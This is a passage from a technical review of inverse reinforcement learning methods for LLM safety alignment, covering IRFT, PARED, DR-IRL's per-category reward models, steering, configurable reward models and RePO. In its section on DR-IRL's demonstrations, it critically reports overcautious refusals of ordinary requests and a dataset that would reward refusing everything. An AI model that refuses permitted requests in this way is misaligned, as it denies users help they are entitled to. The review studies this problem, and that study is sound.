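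$$r_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_\phi(x)$$

Between two answers to the same prompt $Z$ cancels, so the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\theta$ again stands for the policy's parameters. Training makes the demonstration more probable and the policy's own earlier answer less probable.

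IRFT is identical to self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) if the policy generates its answers only once, before training starts. Other researchers had derived SPIN as a game in which one player imitates the demonstrations and the other distinguishes the imitations from the originals. IRFT has the policy generate new answers more often, and Li and colleagues recommend five rounds.

IRFT differs from supervised fine-tuning because its logistic function gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, and because it uses answers that an older version of the policy wrote. Without these two features, the loss would use a plain difference and fresh answers at every step. The probabilities of all answers add up to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers is always zero. The push against those answers would therefore average out to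 zero, leaving only the push towards the demonstrations, which is supervised fine-tuning with added noise.

### An example with three answers

To show how their approach differs from supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues imagine a prompt with three possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is the third answer. Rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum $R$.

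Supervised fine-tuning gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 100%. IRL gives it the maximum reward and the others zero, so its probability is $e^{R/\beta}/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$ and each of the others has $1/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$. (The paper prints a 2 in the second numerator, which would make the probabilities add up to more than one.)

| Maximum reward divided by $\beta$ | Demonstrated answer | Each other answer |
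|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 11% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% |

Li and colleagues see it as an advantage that the other answers keep some probability, because a pretrained model already contains useful information. That makes sense if the other answers are different but equally good refusals. But if one of them is the phishing guide, a model with a ratio of 2 would produce it 11% of the time.

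### Where could an improvement come from?

The last row of the table points to a general problem with the argument for IRL. Any policy $\pi$ that gives only answers the reference model can produce is optimal for the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the reward can take any form, requiring the policy to be optimal for some reward rules out none of these policies, and the reward with the highest likelihood leads to the same policy as supervised fine-tuning. Any improvement over supervised fine-tuning has to come from limits on the reward, from how the reward generalises, or from training on the policy's own answers.

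In the three-answer example, the limit was an explicit cap. Real reward models have softer limits, since a network trained briefly can't learn a separate score for every text. But a policy trained with supervised fine-tuning is also a finite network, and stopping its training early also leaves some probability on other answers.

Generalisation is a better reason to expect an improvement. A reward model that has learned what good refusals have in common can score answers to prompts that have no demonstrations, and developers can then train the policy on those prompts. Whether the reward model learns this depends on the data, and the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

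Li et al. and Zeng et al. most emphasize training on the policy's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to continue text from the demonstrations, but in use it continues its own text. If its reply to the card request begins with "Sure", no demonstration has taught it how to get back to a refusal, and one mistake can lead to more. During IRL training, the policy writes whole answers, so a reply that starts badly gets a low score.

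The theory behind this worry is less settled than it was. Zeng and colleagues cite a result that an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. They also cite newer work in which a policy that minimises the imitation loss exactly does not deteriorate over long sequences, but they add that neural networks cannot minimise it exactly. The case for IRL over plain imitation therefore depends on experiments.

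### Scores without a common zero

The derivation also shows that, as with preference pairs, the data determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, because $Z(x)$ scales by the matching factor, and the constant can be different for every prompt.

Suppose a reward model for fraud gives the refusal a 5 and the phishing guide a 3, while a reward model for self-harm gives a safe answer a 1 and a dangerous one a −1. With the same $\beta$, both favour the safe answer equally strongly. Yet the phishing guide scores higher than the safe answer about self-harm, so a filter that let through everything above 2 would pass the guide and block the safe answer.

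GRPO avoids this problem because it subtracts the average score for the prompt. It still arises when a developer compares raw scores across prompts, for instance to find the harm category in which a policy does worst. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward becomes unique once the score of one reference answer is known, so a developer could set the score of a stock refusal to zero for every prompt.

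Even then, the gaps may not be comparable between separately trained reward models. Although $\beta$ fixes their size in theory, in practice the logistic loss keeps favoring wider gaps for as long as training continues. A reward model that trained for longer, or on an easier category, will therefore tend to produce larger gaps.

### The first experiments

Li and colleagues tested RFT on Pythia-1.4B, a small model for 2024, with a 1-billion-parameter reward model. They trained on only the preferred answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, and used the rejected answers for testing. On test prompts, the model from supervised fine-tuning gave the rejected answers a higher probability than the preferred ones. The RFT and IRFT models gave the preferred answers a higher probability, although they were also trained without rejected answers.

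RFT's answers also scored better than those of supervised fine-tuning. However, the reward model that scored them had also selected the 10,000 training examples, so both methods were trained to produce answers that this model scores highly.

IRFT was tested on a leaderboard of six tests covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. It raised the average score of a supervised fine-tuned Zephyr-7B from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN reached 61.02 after its second round, so generating answers more often, as IRFT does, added almost nothing. For Pythia-1.4B, the best average was 37.69, compared with 37.27 for supervised fine-tuning. None of the six tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

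A later comparison by Zeng and colleagues gives a better reason to keep a separate reward model. They started from a Mistral-7B model that scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation. SPIN raised the score to 6.16 in its first round, but it fell to 3.29 in the second. IRL with an explicit reward model reached 6.33 and then 6.60. The comparison covers only one starting model, but the drop is large enough to suggest that repeated training without a reward model is unstable.

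### Telling demonstrations from imitations

A second family of methods gets its reward from a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether an answer came from the demonstrations or from the policy. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) derive this reward in *Inverse-RLignment* by considering how to measure the distance between the demonstrators' answers and the policy's.

The forward KL divergence is large when the policy gives a low probability to something a demonstrator would write. Minimising it is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning and leads the policy to spread its probability over everything in the data. The reverse KL divergence is large when the policy writes something a demonstrator would not. Minimising this one seems closer to what safety requires, since a model needs only a few good ways to refuse but should never give a harmful answer.

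To minimise the reverse divergence, one needs the probability that the demonstrators would have written the policy's answer, which nobody knows. A discriminator can estimate it. If $d_{\text{demo}}$ and $d_\pi$ are the two probabilities of an answer, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(y \mid x) = \frac{d_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{d_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x) + d_\pi(y \mid x)}$$

and $\log D^* - \log(1 - D^*)$ is the logarithm of their ratio, which serves as the reward. An answer that demonstrators are four times as likely to write as the policy gets a $D^*$ of 0.8 and a reward of 1.39.

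A discriminator may learn to recognize who wrote an answer instead of what makes it good. Sun and van der Schaar reduced this risk by taking the positive examples from the fine-tuned model instead of the demonstrations, and the negative examples from the same model before fine-tuning. They kept the trained discriminator fixed and used it to pick the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. They left training the discriminator and policy in alternation to later work.

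### PARED: a reward with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, which uses that alternating training but gives the discriminator only eight numbers per answer: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five proportions that describe the answer's topic, and its length. Another language model, Gemma 3 27B, assigns the two scores. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 weights that a developer can read. The reward is $\log D$.

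Despite what the paper's title suggests, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations. It followed different instructions for each of two audiences, adults and children. Each audience has its own discriminator, but a single policy serves both, and its prompt specifies the audience. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO and kept refitting the discriminators to its latest answers, because a frozen discriminator could lead the policy to write longer and longer answers.

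The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. The researchers gave the judge each pair in both orders and left out pairs where its two verdicts disagreed.

| Demonstrations | Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Supervised fine-tuning | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
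| 4,000 | PARED alone | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| 4,000 | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| 4,000 | Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |
| 500 | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.9% | 68.6% | 57.9% |
| 500 | PARED alone | 68.2% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| 500 | Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 57.8% | 72.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning alone scored seven points higher than PARED alone. With 500, PARED alone scored higher overall, but supervised fine-tuning was still better for children, for whom the demonstrations were stricter. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore hard to replace for a developer who mainly wants cautious answers. PARED was most useful as a second stage, where it added about seven points with either number of demonstrations. Its lead over DPO as a second stage is less certain because the 95% confidence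 intervals overlap slightly.

These results show that demonstrations can still improve a model after it has imitated them, but not that IRL supplied most of the improvement. Wiliński and colleagues also trained the policy on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator. Starting from the original Qwen model, this reached 72.4%, about the same as PARED. After supervised fine-tuning, it reached only 73.8%, well below PARED's 85.8%. On Gemma 3 4B, the plain average reached 75.9% and PARED only 61.8%, both after supervised fine-tuning, so a reward learned from demonstrations can do worse than two scores from a competent judge.

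It is also doubtful that PARED works by matching the demonstrations. Further training with PARED after supervised fine-tuning improved Qwen's win rate, but a measure of the distance between Qwen's features and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236.

In a separate experiment, discriminators compared GPT-5.1's demonstrations with answers from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and scored the demonstration higher in 87.5% of pairs. The figure fell to 67.6% when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the audience instructions and the other with neutral instructions. Much of what the first discriminators had learned was probably the difference between the two models' styles. When they picked the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, their choice had a win rate of 58.2% over a random answer from the same set.

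For rare hazards, the choice of features is the main limitation. PARED learns from demonstrations how much weight to give to harmlessness, but the harmlessness score comes from Gemma. If Gemma fails to recognise a veiled request for a method of self-harm, more demonstrations about self-harm would not teach it to do so. The reward models in RFT and DR-IRL take the full text as input, so they could learn to recognise such a request, but they could also learn irrelevant details, and their weights are not interpretable.

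### Other variants

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) surveys the wider field. Zeng and colleagues describe a variant that fits one reward model to both demonstrations and preference pairs. Adding general chat demonstrations to a preference dataset raised the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions from 69.2% to 76.8%, but on safety questions only from 63.7% to 64.0%, so demonstrations of ordinary conversation apparently do little to improve a reward model's judgments about harm.

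*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to estimate a reward after every token instead of one for the whole answer. The model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each reward, and the standard deviation measures how uncertain that reward is. Per-token rewards could in principle locate the sentence where an answer to the card request turns from general advice into instructions.

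In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) object to alternating between updates to the reward and to a policy, because the reward then depends on the text that policy happened to generate. They propose learning the reward from expert data alone, so that developers can inspect it, correct it and reuse it with other models. So far they have illustrated this proposal only in a three-dimensional toy world.

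## How are separate reward models built for separate harm categories, and do they beat a single one?

DR-IRL runs the reward-learning half of Li and colleagues' method once for each of seven harm categories and keeps the seven resulting networks separate. Cheng and colleagues took the idea from membership inference attacks, in which an attacker trains "shadow" models that imitate a target model to try to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. They therefore call each network a "shadow reward model".

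### The demonstrations

The 1,000 harmful instructions per category come from two public collections, Do-Not-Answer and Safety-Prompts. The five-word limit on each reasoning step comes from a prompting technique called Chain of Draft. The prompt also asked the language model why it had refused the instruction, although it had not yet refused anything. The model therefore had to give reasons whether or not good ones existed, which probably explains the "language barrier" in the answer about rural children.

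Short drafts save computation. Qwen-2-7B used an average of 74.9 tokens with the more usual Chain of Thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning at length. Chain of Draft reduced this to 18.1 tokens, and accuracy rose slightly, from 91.9% to 94.1%. But five words leave little room for a reason specific to the request.

Cheng and colleagues print nine samples, five about crime and four about discrimination. Four of the nine are questionable:

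| Instruction | Demonstrated answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee wants revenge on a company | Refuses, citing a bad personal experience | Gives the user's grievance as the model's reason |
| How could a thief enter a house without a key? | Refuses for security reasons | A homeowner could ask the same question |
| Men also face unfair treatment quite often | Refuses, calling the comparison false | An ordinary opinion that a model could discuss |
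| Rural children are less clever than city children | Refuses, citing a language barrier | The reason is false |

Cheng and colleagues checked some of the data by hand. They chose these samples to illustrate the data, so the rest is unlikely to be much better.

The dataset also contains no harmless instructions with helpful answers. Nearly every demonstration is a refusal, so a reward for refusing everything would fit the data almost perfectly. Balancing the categories doesn't fix this, because all seven have the same gap. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge in *HAIR*, an earlier version of the paper, that the partly synthetic data may miss subtle cultural cues and rare adversarial patterns. Having 1,000 examples per category doesn't guarantee that any of these long-tail cases appear.

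### Training one category reward model

The reward model for crime starts as a copy of the language model that developers want to align, either Qwen-2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. As in Li and colleagues' method, training raises the scores of the demonstrated refusals and lowers those of the policy's own answers. Cheng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, process 16 instructions at a time and go through the category's data three to five times. With 1,000 demonstrations, that is roughly 190 to 315 updates. The network has seven or eight billion parameters, so it could memorise much of the data.

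In the printed algorithm, the policy also changes between rounds, set by the exact formula for the best policy under the current reward. Nobody can compute that formula for a real language model, and the implementation notes describe a simpler procedure that compares the demonstrations with samples from the original model, used as the reference policy. The reward model therefore probably learned by comparing the demonstrations with only the original model's answers.

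Cheng and colleagues freeze the reward model after training it and use it only to score answers during GRPO. DR-IRL leaves out the later rounds of Li and colleagues' algorithm, so the crime reward model scores answers from a policy that has changed since the reward model was trained.

### The ranking test

Cheng and colleagues tested the reward models on 1,000 sampled prompts per category. They paired each curated refusal with a reply the language model gave before alignment, and counted a pair as correctly ranked if the reward model scored the refusal higher. The table shows the percentage of correct rankings for the category reward models and for two general ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic.

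| Category | OpenAI | Anthropic | Category reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 83.1 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Unfairness and discrimination | 81.9 | 84.2 | 91.8 |
| Crime | 79.7 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| Physical harm | 80.5 | 83.4 | 90.9 |
| Mental health | 82.3 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Privacy and property | 78.9 | 82.0 | 89.6 |
| Ethics | 80.1 | 83.8 | 90.8 |
| Average | 80.9 | 83.7 | 91.1 |

The test is much easier for the category reward models than for the other two, because they were trained to prefer the curated refusal to the model's own reply, which is what the test measures. The test prompts may well be the same ones used in training, since each category has 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 test prompts, and Cheng and colleagues don't say that they held any out.

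The test also counts the curated refusal as correct even when the other answer is better. Suppose the unaligned model replies to the remark about rural children by explaining that intelligence doesn't depend on where a child grows up. A general reward model that scored this reply higher than the "language barrier" refusal would lose a point. Such cases could account for some of the gap of seven to ten points, and some could also come from the category reward models recognising the drafts' unusual format.

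Even taken at face value, the figures give little support to the idea that general reward models neglect some categories. The OpenAI model's scores range from 78.9% to 83.1% and the Anthropic model's from 82.0% to 85.6%, so neither does conspicuously badly in any category. The seven categories may be too broad to show a weakness, since "mental health" could include many ordinary prompts about stress and only a few about self-harm.

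A fairer test would use new prompts, each with two answers from other models, and have people judge which answer is safer. It would also include a single reward model trained by IRL on all seven categories, so that the only difference was whether each category had its own model.

### One reward model against seven

Cheng and colleagues compared one reward model with seven indirectly, by training a policy against each and testing the policies. One of the two tests, WildChat, draws on real conversations with ChatGPT. Higher scores are better on both tests.

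| | One reward model | Seven reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | About 100 GPU-hours | About 120 GPU-hours |
| StrongReject | 0.9182 | 0.9361 |
| WildChat | 71.48% | 74.21% |

The seven models used 20% more computation and removed 22% of the remaining shortfall on StrongReject and about 10% on WildChat. Those gains would justify the extra computation if they were reliable, but they are small, at 1.8 and 2.7 points. The paper gives some reason to doubt differences of that size, because it reports an XSTest score of 97.87% for DR-IRL in this comparison and 99.00% in its main results.

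The comparison also does not show that the harm categories caused the improvement. Seven reward models have seven times as many parameters as one, and the extra capacity alone might help. A control could divide the 7,000 demonstrations into seven random groups and train a reward model on each. If the resulting policy did as well as DR-IRL's, sorting by harm would be unnecessary.

The scores also combine results from many kinds of request. Separate reward models are meant to protect neglected categories, so the improvement should be greatest there. An overall gain could equally come from slightly better refusals of the most common requests.

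### Who assigns the category?

Each instruction in the dataset has one category label, and during training the reward model for that category scores the whole group of answers. Labels are unnecessary after training because the policy answers requests without a reward model.

If a developer wants to train on unlabelled requests, such as records of real conversations, or use the reward models to filter answers, someone has to sort the requests by harm category or train a classifier to do it. A sorting mistake would send a request to a reward model that was not trained on that kind of harm.

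The first version of the paper (March 2025), which Cheng and colleagues called SRMIR, compared this routing by category with a weighted sum of all the reward models' scores:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{7} w_j\, R_j(x,y)$$

A sum with fixed weights needs no labels, but it includes scores from reward models that weren't trained on that kind of request. Suppose the crime model scores the refusal of the card request 2 points above the phishing guide, while the discrimination model, which wasn't trained on such requests, scores the guide 3 points above the refusal. If each model has a weight of one half, the guide's total is half a point higher. Separately trained reward models also have different scales, so the one with the widest gaps between scores can dominate the sum just because of its scale. DR-IRL uses only routing and doesn't sum the scores.

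Routing has difficulty with requests that belong to two categories, such as the card request, because only one reward model scores them. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case, a request about suicide with a firearm, which involves both self-harm and violence. Under two existing safety methods, the model offered crisis support and then gave dangerous details about firearms. A reward model trained only on self-harm might score this answer highly for its supportive opening.

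Finer categories would make these overlaps more common and increase the resources needed to handle them. At 1,000 demonstrations each, the 44 classes in Xie and colleagues' test would need 44,000 demonstrations. If computation grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, DR-IRL's 120 GPU-hours would become about 750. Storing 44 reward models of eight billion parameters at two bytes per parameter would take about 700 gigabytes, compared with 112 for seven. Developers could load one model at a time, but every new kind of harm would still need its own data and training. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that finer or changing categories would require more resources.

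### Blending categories instead of choosing one

Wang and colleagues avoid the choice by estimating how strongly each category applies to a request. Their method, CAM-Steer, alters the language model's internal activations while the model processes the prompt, a technique called steering. It uses no reward model and leaves the language model's parameters unchanged.

For each of seven harm categories, they average the activations for safe examples and for unsafe ones, and scale both averages to length one to get $s_k$ and $u_k$. A new prompt with scaled activation $z$ then has the margin

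$$m_k = z \cdot u_k - z \cdot s_k$$

which is large when the prompt resembles the unsafe examples more than the safe ones. They convert the margin to a risk $w_k$ between 0 and 1 and blend the safety directions of the categories in proportion to their risks. Finally, they rotate the activation towards the blend by the angle

$$\theta = \left(\max_k w_k\right)\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

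where $\phi_k$ is the largest rotation allowed for category $k$. For a prompt with a risk of 0.8 for fraud and 0.4 for privacy, and limits of 20 and 10 degrees, the weighted average is 16.7 degrees and the rotation is 13.3. If all the risks are zero, the activation stays as it was.

The researchers tested several versions on 1,400 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table shows the percentage of prompts that received a safe answer.

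| Version | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector and direction for all harms | 88.00 | 87.93 | 96.21 |
| All category directions, weighted equally | 91.93 | 90.07 | 96.19 |
| Only the direction of the riskiest category | 93.14 | 90.57 | 97.29 |
| Category directions weighted by risk | 93.79 | 92.71 | 97.50 |

This is better evidence for separating categories than DR-IRL's own comparison, because the gain appears in three models. Choosing only the riskiest category, which is the closest equivalent to routing, achieved most of the gain on Qwen and Gemma and about half of it on Llama. The risk scores ranked a prompt containing a given harm above one without it only 74% to 86% of the time, depending on the category, so rough sorting may be good enough.

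On 628 prompts that each combined two to five harm categories, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 83.3% without steering and 88.9% with CAM-Steer. SafeSteer, an earlier method that received the correct category labels, reached 87.3%.

Wang and colleagues also found that steering gave strong results with as few as ten examples per category, which would hardly be enough to train an eight-billion-parameter reward model on a rare harm. But steering relies on distinctions the language model already makes, so it may fail on a hazard the model doesn't recognise. Steering's success also doesn't show that separate reward models would have the same advantage.

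### One reward model with written rules

A single reward model can also treat harms differently if its input includes a description of what counts as harmful. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) built one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*. It takes a conversation, the answer to judge and a list of safety rules, with a paragraph for each category. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the word "safe" versus "unsafe".

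An ordinary reward model could learn to ignore the rules, because the same answers are harmful under most of them. To prevent this, the researchers varied the rules while keeping the conversations the same. A language model wrote one new rule that would make a given answer unsafe and another that would leave it safe. Adding the first rule to the list changed the correct label, so the reward model had to use the text of the rules.

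They also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule. A strict rule on violence might ban any description of an injury, and a lenient one only graphic mutilation. Since language models don't always write the rule that researchers ask for, Jiang and colleagues checked each pair with a classifier. They kept it only if they could be confident that the strict version caught at least 95% of what the lenient version caught. If $s(x,y,p)$ is the logarithm of the odds that answer $y$ is safe under rules $p$, the training loss for a pair is

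$$L = -\log\sigma\big(s(x,y,p_{\text{lenient}}) - s(x,y,p_{\text{strict}}) - m\big)$$

with $m$ as a minimum margin. (The paper prints the two scores the other way round, which would reward the model for finding an answer safer under stricter rules.) This is another Bradley-Terry comparison, but between two sets of rules for one answer instead of two answers to one prompt.

The varied rules helped most on CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts with special rules for settings such as a game studio or a language-learning service. Adding the varied rules raised the reward model's F1 score, which combines the share of violations it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, from 81.5% to 94.6%. On ordinary preference pairs about safety, the added rules made almost no difference. The model ranked 76.3% of pairs correctly with them and 76.6% without them.

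In a further test, the network marked 84% of harmful answers as unsafe under strict rules. The rate fell only to 72% when the researchers deleted the relevant category from the rules, but to 14% when they replaced it with explicit permission. Jiang and colleagues regard the remaining caution as a bias towards common safety norms. This bias could be useful for long-tail hazards, because the network still catches many harms that the rules omit. DR-IRL, by contrast, has no reward model for harms outside its seven categories.

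The researchers then trained Mistral-7B using their reward model's score multiplied by a helpfulness score. This reward gave the best combined result in all five settings they report, and with two training methods. But with the reinforcement learning method, average safety was lower than when the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the safety reward (0.81 against 0.90), while average helpfulness was much higher (4.80 against 3.61). A developer mainly worried about rare and severe harm might not want that trade-off.

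With written rules, a developer can add a harm category by writing a paragraph instead of collecting 1,000 demonstrations. But the network may still misapply that paragraph to a harm unlike any in its training. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their model with separate category reward models, so their results don't show which approach is better.

### Separate scores from a shared network

A middle option between one reward model and seven is a network with shared layers and several small output layers, called heads, that each produce a score. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three such designs for a model that answers questions about images. GPT-4o had rated each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness and chosen how much each quality should count for that question.

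The simplest design has one head that predicts only the weighted total. In the sequential design, separate heads first learn helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then freeze these heads and train a small network to combine their scores. In the parallel design, all the heads learn at once, with the loss

$$L = -(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_w(x,y_c) - r_w(x,y_r)\big)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf r(x,y) - \mathbf s\rVert^2\right]$$

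Here $y_c$ is the better answer, $y_r$ the worse one and $r_w$ the weighted score. The second term compares the vector of predicted scores $\mathbf r$ with GPT-4o's ratings $\mathbf s$.

On pairs whose ratings differed by at least 2 points, the single head ranked 79.1% correctly, the sequential design 85.5% and the parallel design 96.3%. The parallel design was also more accurate than the sequential one on harmlessness alone (92.6% against 87.9%). Joint training therefore appears to help a head learn its own subject. Wen and colleagues explain this with a theorem that heads trained together have smaller errors because correlated tasks provide information about one another.

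That is an argument against DR-IRL's complete separation. A shared network with seven heads would still score each category separately, while using what the categories have in common. However, Pragma-VL's heads score helpfulness and harmlessness, and every answer is rated for both. In DR-IRL's data, each instruction is labeled for only one category, so the heads would gain less from sharing a network. The theorem also builds on results for large samples, so it may not apply to rare hazards, which have few examples. Finally, the single head was trained only on the weighted total, which gave it less information to learn from.

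### When a good average hides unsafe answers

However developers divide the reward, they have to decide whether good scores in one place may make up for bad scores in another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem safety compensation. It arises in methods that make a model as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit:

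$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[C(x,y)\right] \le 0$$

The learned cost $C$ is negative for safe answers and positive for unsafe ones. In the researchers' example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though the second answer is unsafe. Training then puts no pressure on the model to correct that answer and concentrates on helpfulness.

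Their method, RePO, counts only the positive costs and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) - \lambda\,\max(C(x,y),\,0)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness reward and $\lambda$ grows for as long as unsafe answers remain, up to a cap. The costs in the example become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, and making the safe answer even safer no longer helps. Peng and colleagues compared RePO with two methods that limit the average, SafeRLHF and SACPO. The table gives the percentage of safe answers according to the cost model and to GPT-4, which judged a different set of prompts.

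| Training | Alpaca-7B, cost model | Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | Llama3.2-3B, cost model | Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0 | 23.7 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| SACPO | 80.7 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

RePO does best by both measures. GPT-4's lower figures are more reliable evidence of how well it works, because the cost model also supplied the training signal.

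A low cost in one harm category can compensate for a high cost in another, just as it can between prompts. Suppose an answer to the request about suicide with a firearm has a cost of −3 for self-harm, because it offers support, and a cost of 1 for violence, because it includes dangerous details. The sum is −2, which looks safe. Taking the higher cost instead gives 1, which correctly marks the answer as unsafe.

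Taking the worst score requires a meaningful zero in every category. Peng and colleagues' cost model has one because it learned from labels that mark individual answers as safe or unsafe. DR-IRL's reward models learned only from differences between answers, so a developer would have to calibrate them first.

DR-IRL's routing prevents a high reward on one prompt from offsetting a low reward on another. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so an excellent refusal about fraud can't cancel a harmful answer about self-harm. But when researchers evaluate the finished policy, averaging scores across categories can still hide a weak one. If a test had seven equally large categories, an overall score of 0.936 could mean 0.97 in six of them and 0.73 in the seventh.

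## Does scaling the reward by difficulty help with rare hazards?

DR-IRL's seven reward models determine which answers it favours, but not how much each prompt counts in training. Cheng and colleagues argue that plain GRPO gives trivial and difficult prompts the same weight, so the model trains too little on rare but high-impact threats. They therefore multiply each prompt's advantages by the hardness coefficient.

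### How the coefficient works

The calculation compares two answers to the same prompt, the demonstration and a fresh answer from the current policy. A language model splits both into short, self-contained sentences, and a text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the sentences are in meaning. For each of the $n$ sentences $s_k$ in the demonstration, DR-IRL finds the most similar sentence $\tilde s_\ell$ in the policy's answer. It averages these best matches and subtracts the average from 1 to get the difference $\delta$:

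$$\delta = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{\ell}\,\cos\big(\Phi(s_k),\Phi(\tilde s_\ell)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the encoder. Suppose the demonstration for the card request has two sentences, one calling the theft illegal and one declining to take part. If their best matches in the policy's answer have cosines of 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and $\delta$ is 0.4.

The first part of the coefficient, the data term, compares this difference with the mean difference $\bar\delta_c$ in the prompt's harm category:

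$$\alpha^D = \frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta_c)}$$

In a category with a mean of 0.4, a prompt with a difference of 0.8 gets a data term of 1.15, and one with a difference of 0.1 gets 0.88.

The second part, the model term, uses the category reward model. For every prompt in the category, DR-IRL subtracts the reward of the policy's answer from the reward of the demonstration. It averages these gaps twice, once over all prompts ($\bar g_c$) and once without the outliers ($\bar g_c^{\,\text{filtered}}$):

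$$\alpha^M_c = \frac{\sigma(\bar g_c^{\,\text{filtered}})}{\sigma(\bar g_c)}$$

If the average gap is 2.0 over all prompts and 1.8 after filtering, the model term is 0.97 for every prompt in the category.

The product of the two terms multiplies the usual GRPO advantage:

$$A_i = \alpha^D \alpha^M_c \cdot \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The two prompts in the example have coefficients of 1.12 and 0.85. If the card request had the coefficient of 1.12, the advantage of the answer with working instructions would go from −1.26 to about −1.4.

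### How much can it change?

The coefficient has a narrow range. If the cosines lie between 0 and 1, so does $\delta$, and the data term stays between about 0.68 and 1.46. With a category mean of 0.4, it stays between about 0.84 and 1.22. By comparison, in the earlier case of 500 self-harm examples and 9,500 fraud examples, inverse-frequency weighting made each self-harm example count 19 times as much as a fraud example.

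Since the coefficient is the same for all answers to a prompt, it can't change how they rank. If the reward model wrongly scores a phishing guide above a refusal, a coefficient of 1.15 widens the gap between their rewards by 15%.

The coefficient works as a weight on the prompt's reward loss and leaves the penalty for straying from the reference model alone. A prompt with a large coefficient can therefore pull the policy further from the reference model. With the paper's penalty of 0.1, a coefficient of 1.15 has the same effect on the balance between the two as cutting the penalty to 0.087. Cheng and colleagues also multiply the advantage by a constant, 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen, so the two models differ from each other in this respect by more than any two prompts in a category can. (An appendix gives a somewhat different loss, in which the reward multiplies the advantage as well, so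 the code may not match the formula exactly.)

DR-IRL also checks only whether each sentence of the demonstration has a match in the policy's answer, not whether each sentence of the answer has a match in the demonstration. An answer that repeats the demonstrated refusal and then adds working instructions would therefore have a $\delta$ of 0, the lowest possible, and get the lowest weight in its category. The answer about suicide with a firearm, which offered crisis support before giving dangerous details, could get a low weight for the same reason.

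The measure is also noisy because it depends on a single answer from the policy. If the policy refuses the card request four times out of five, the coefficient will be low on most draws and high on the rest.

### Do large coefficients mark easy prompts or hard ones?

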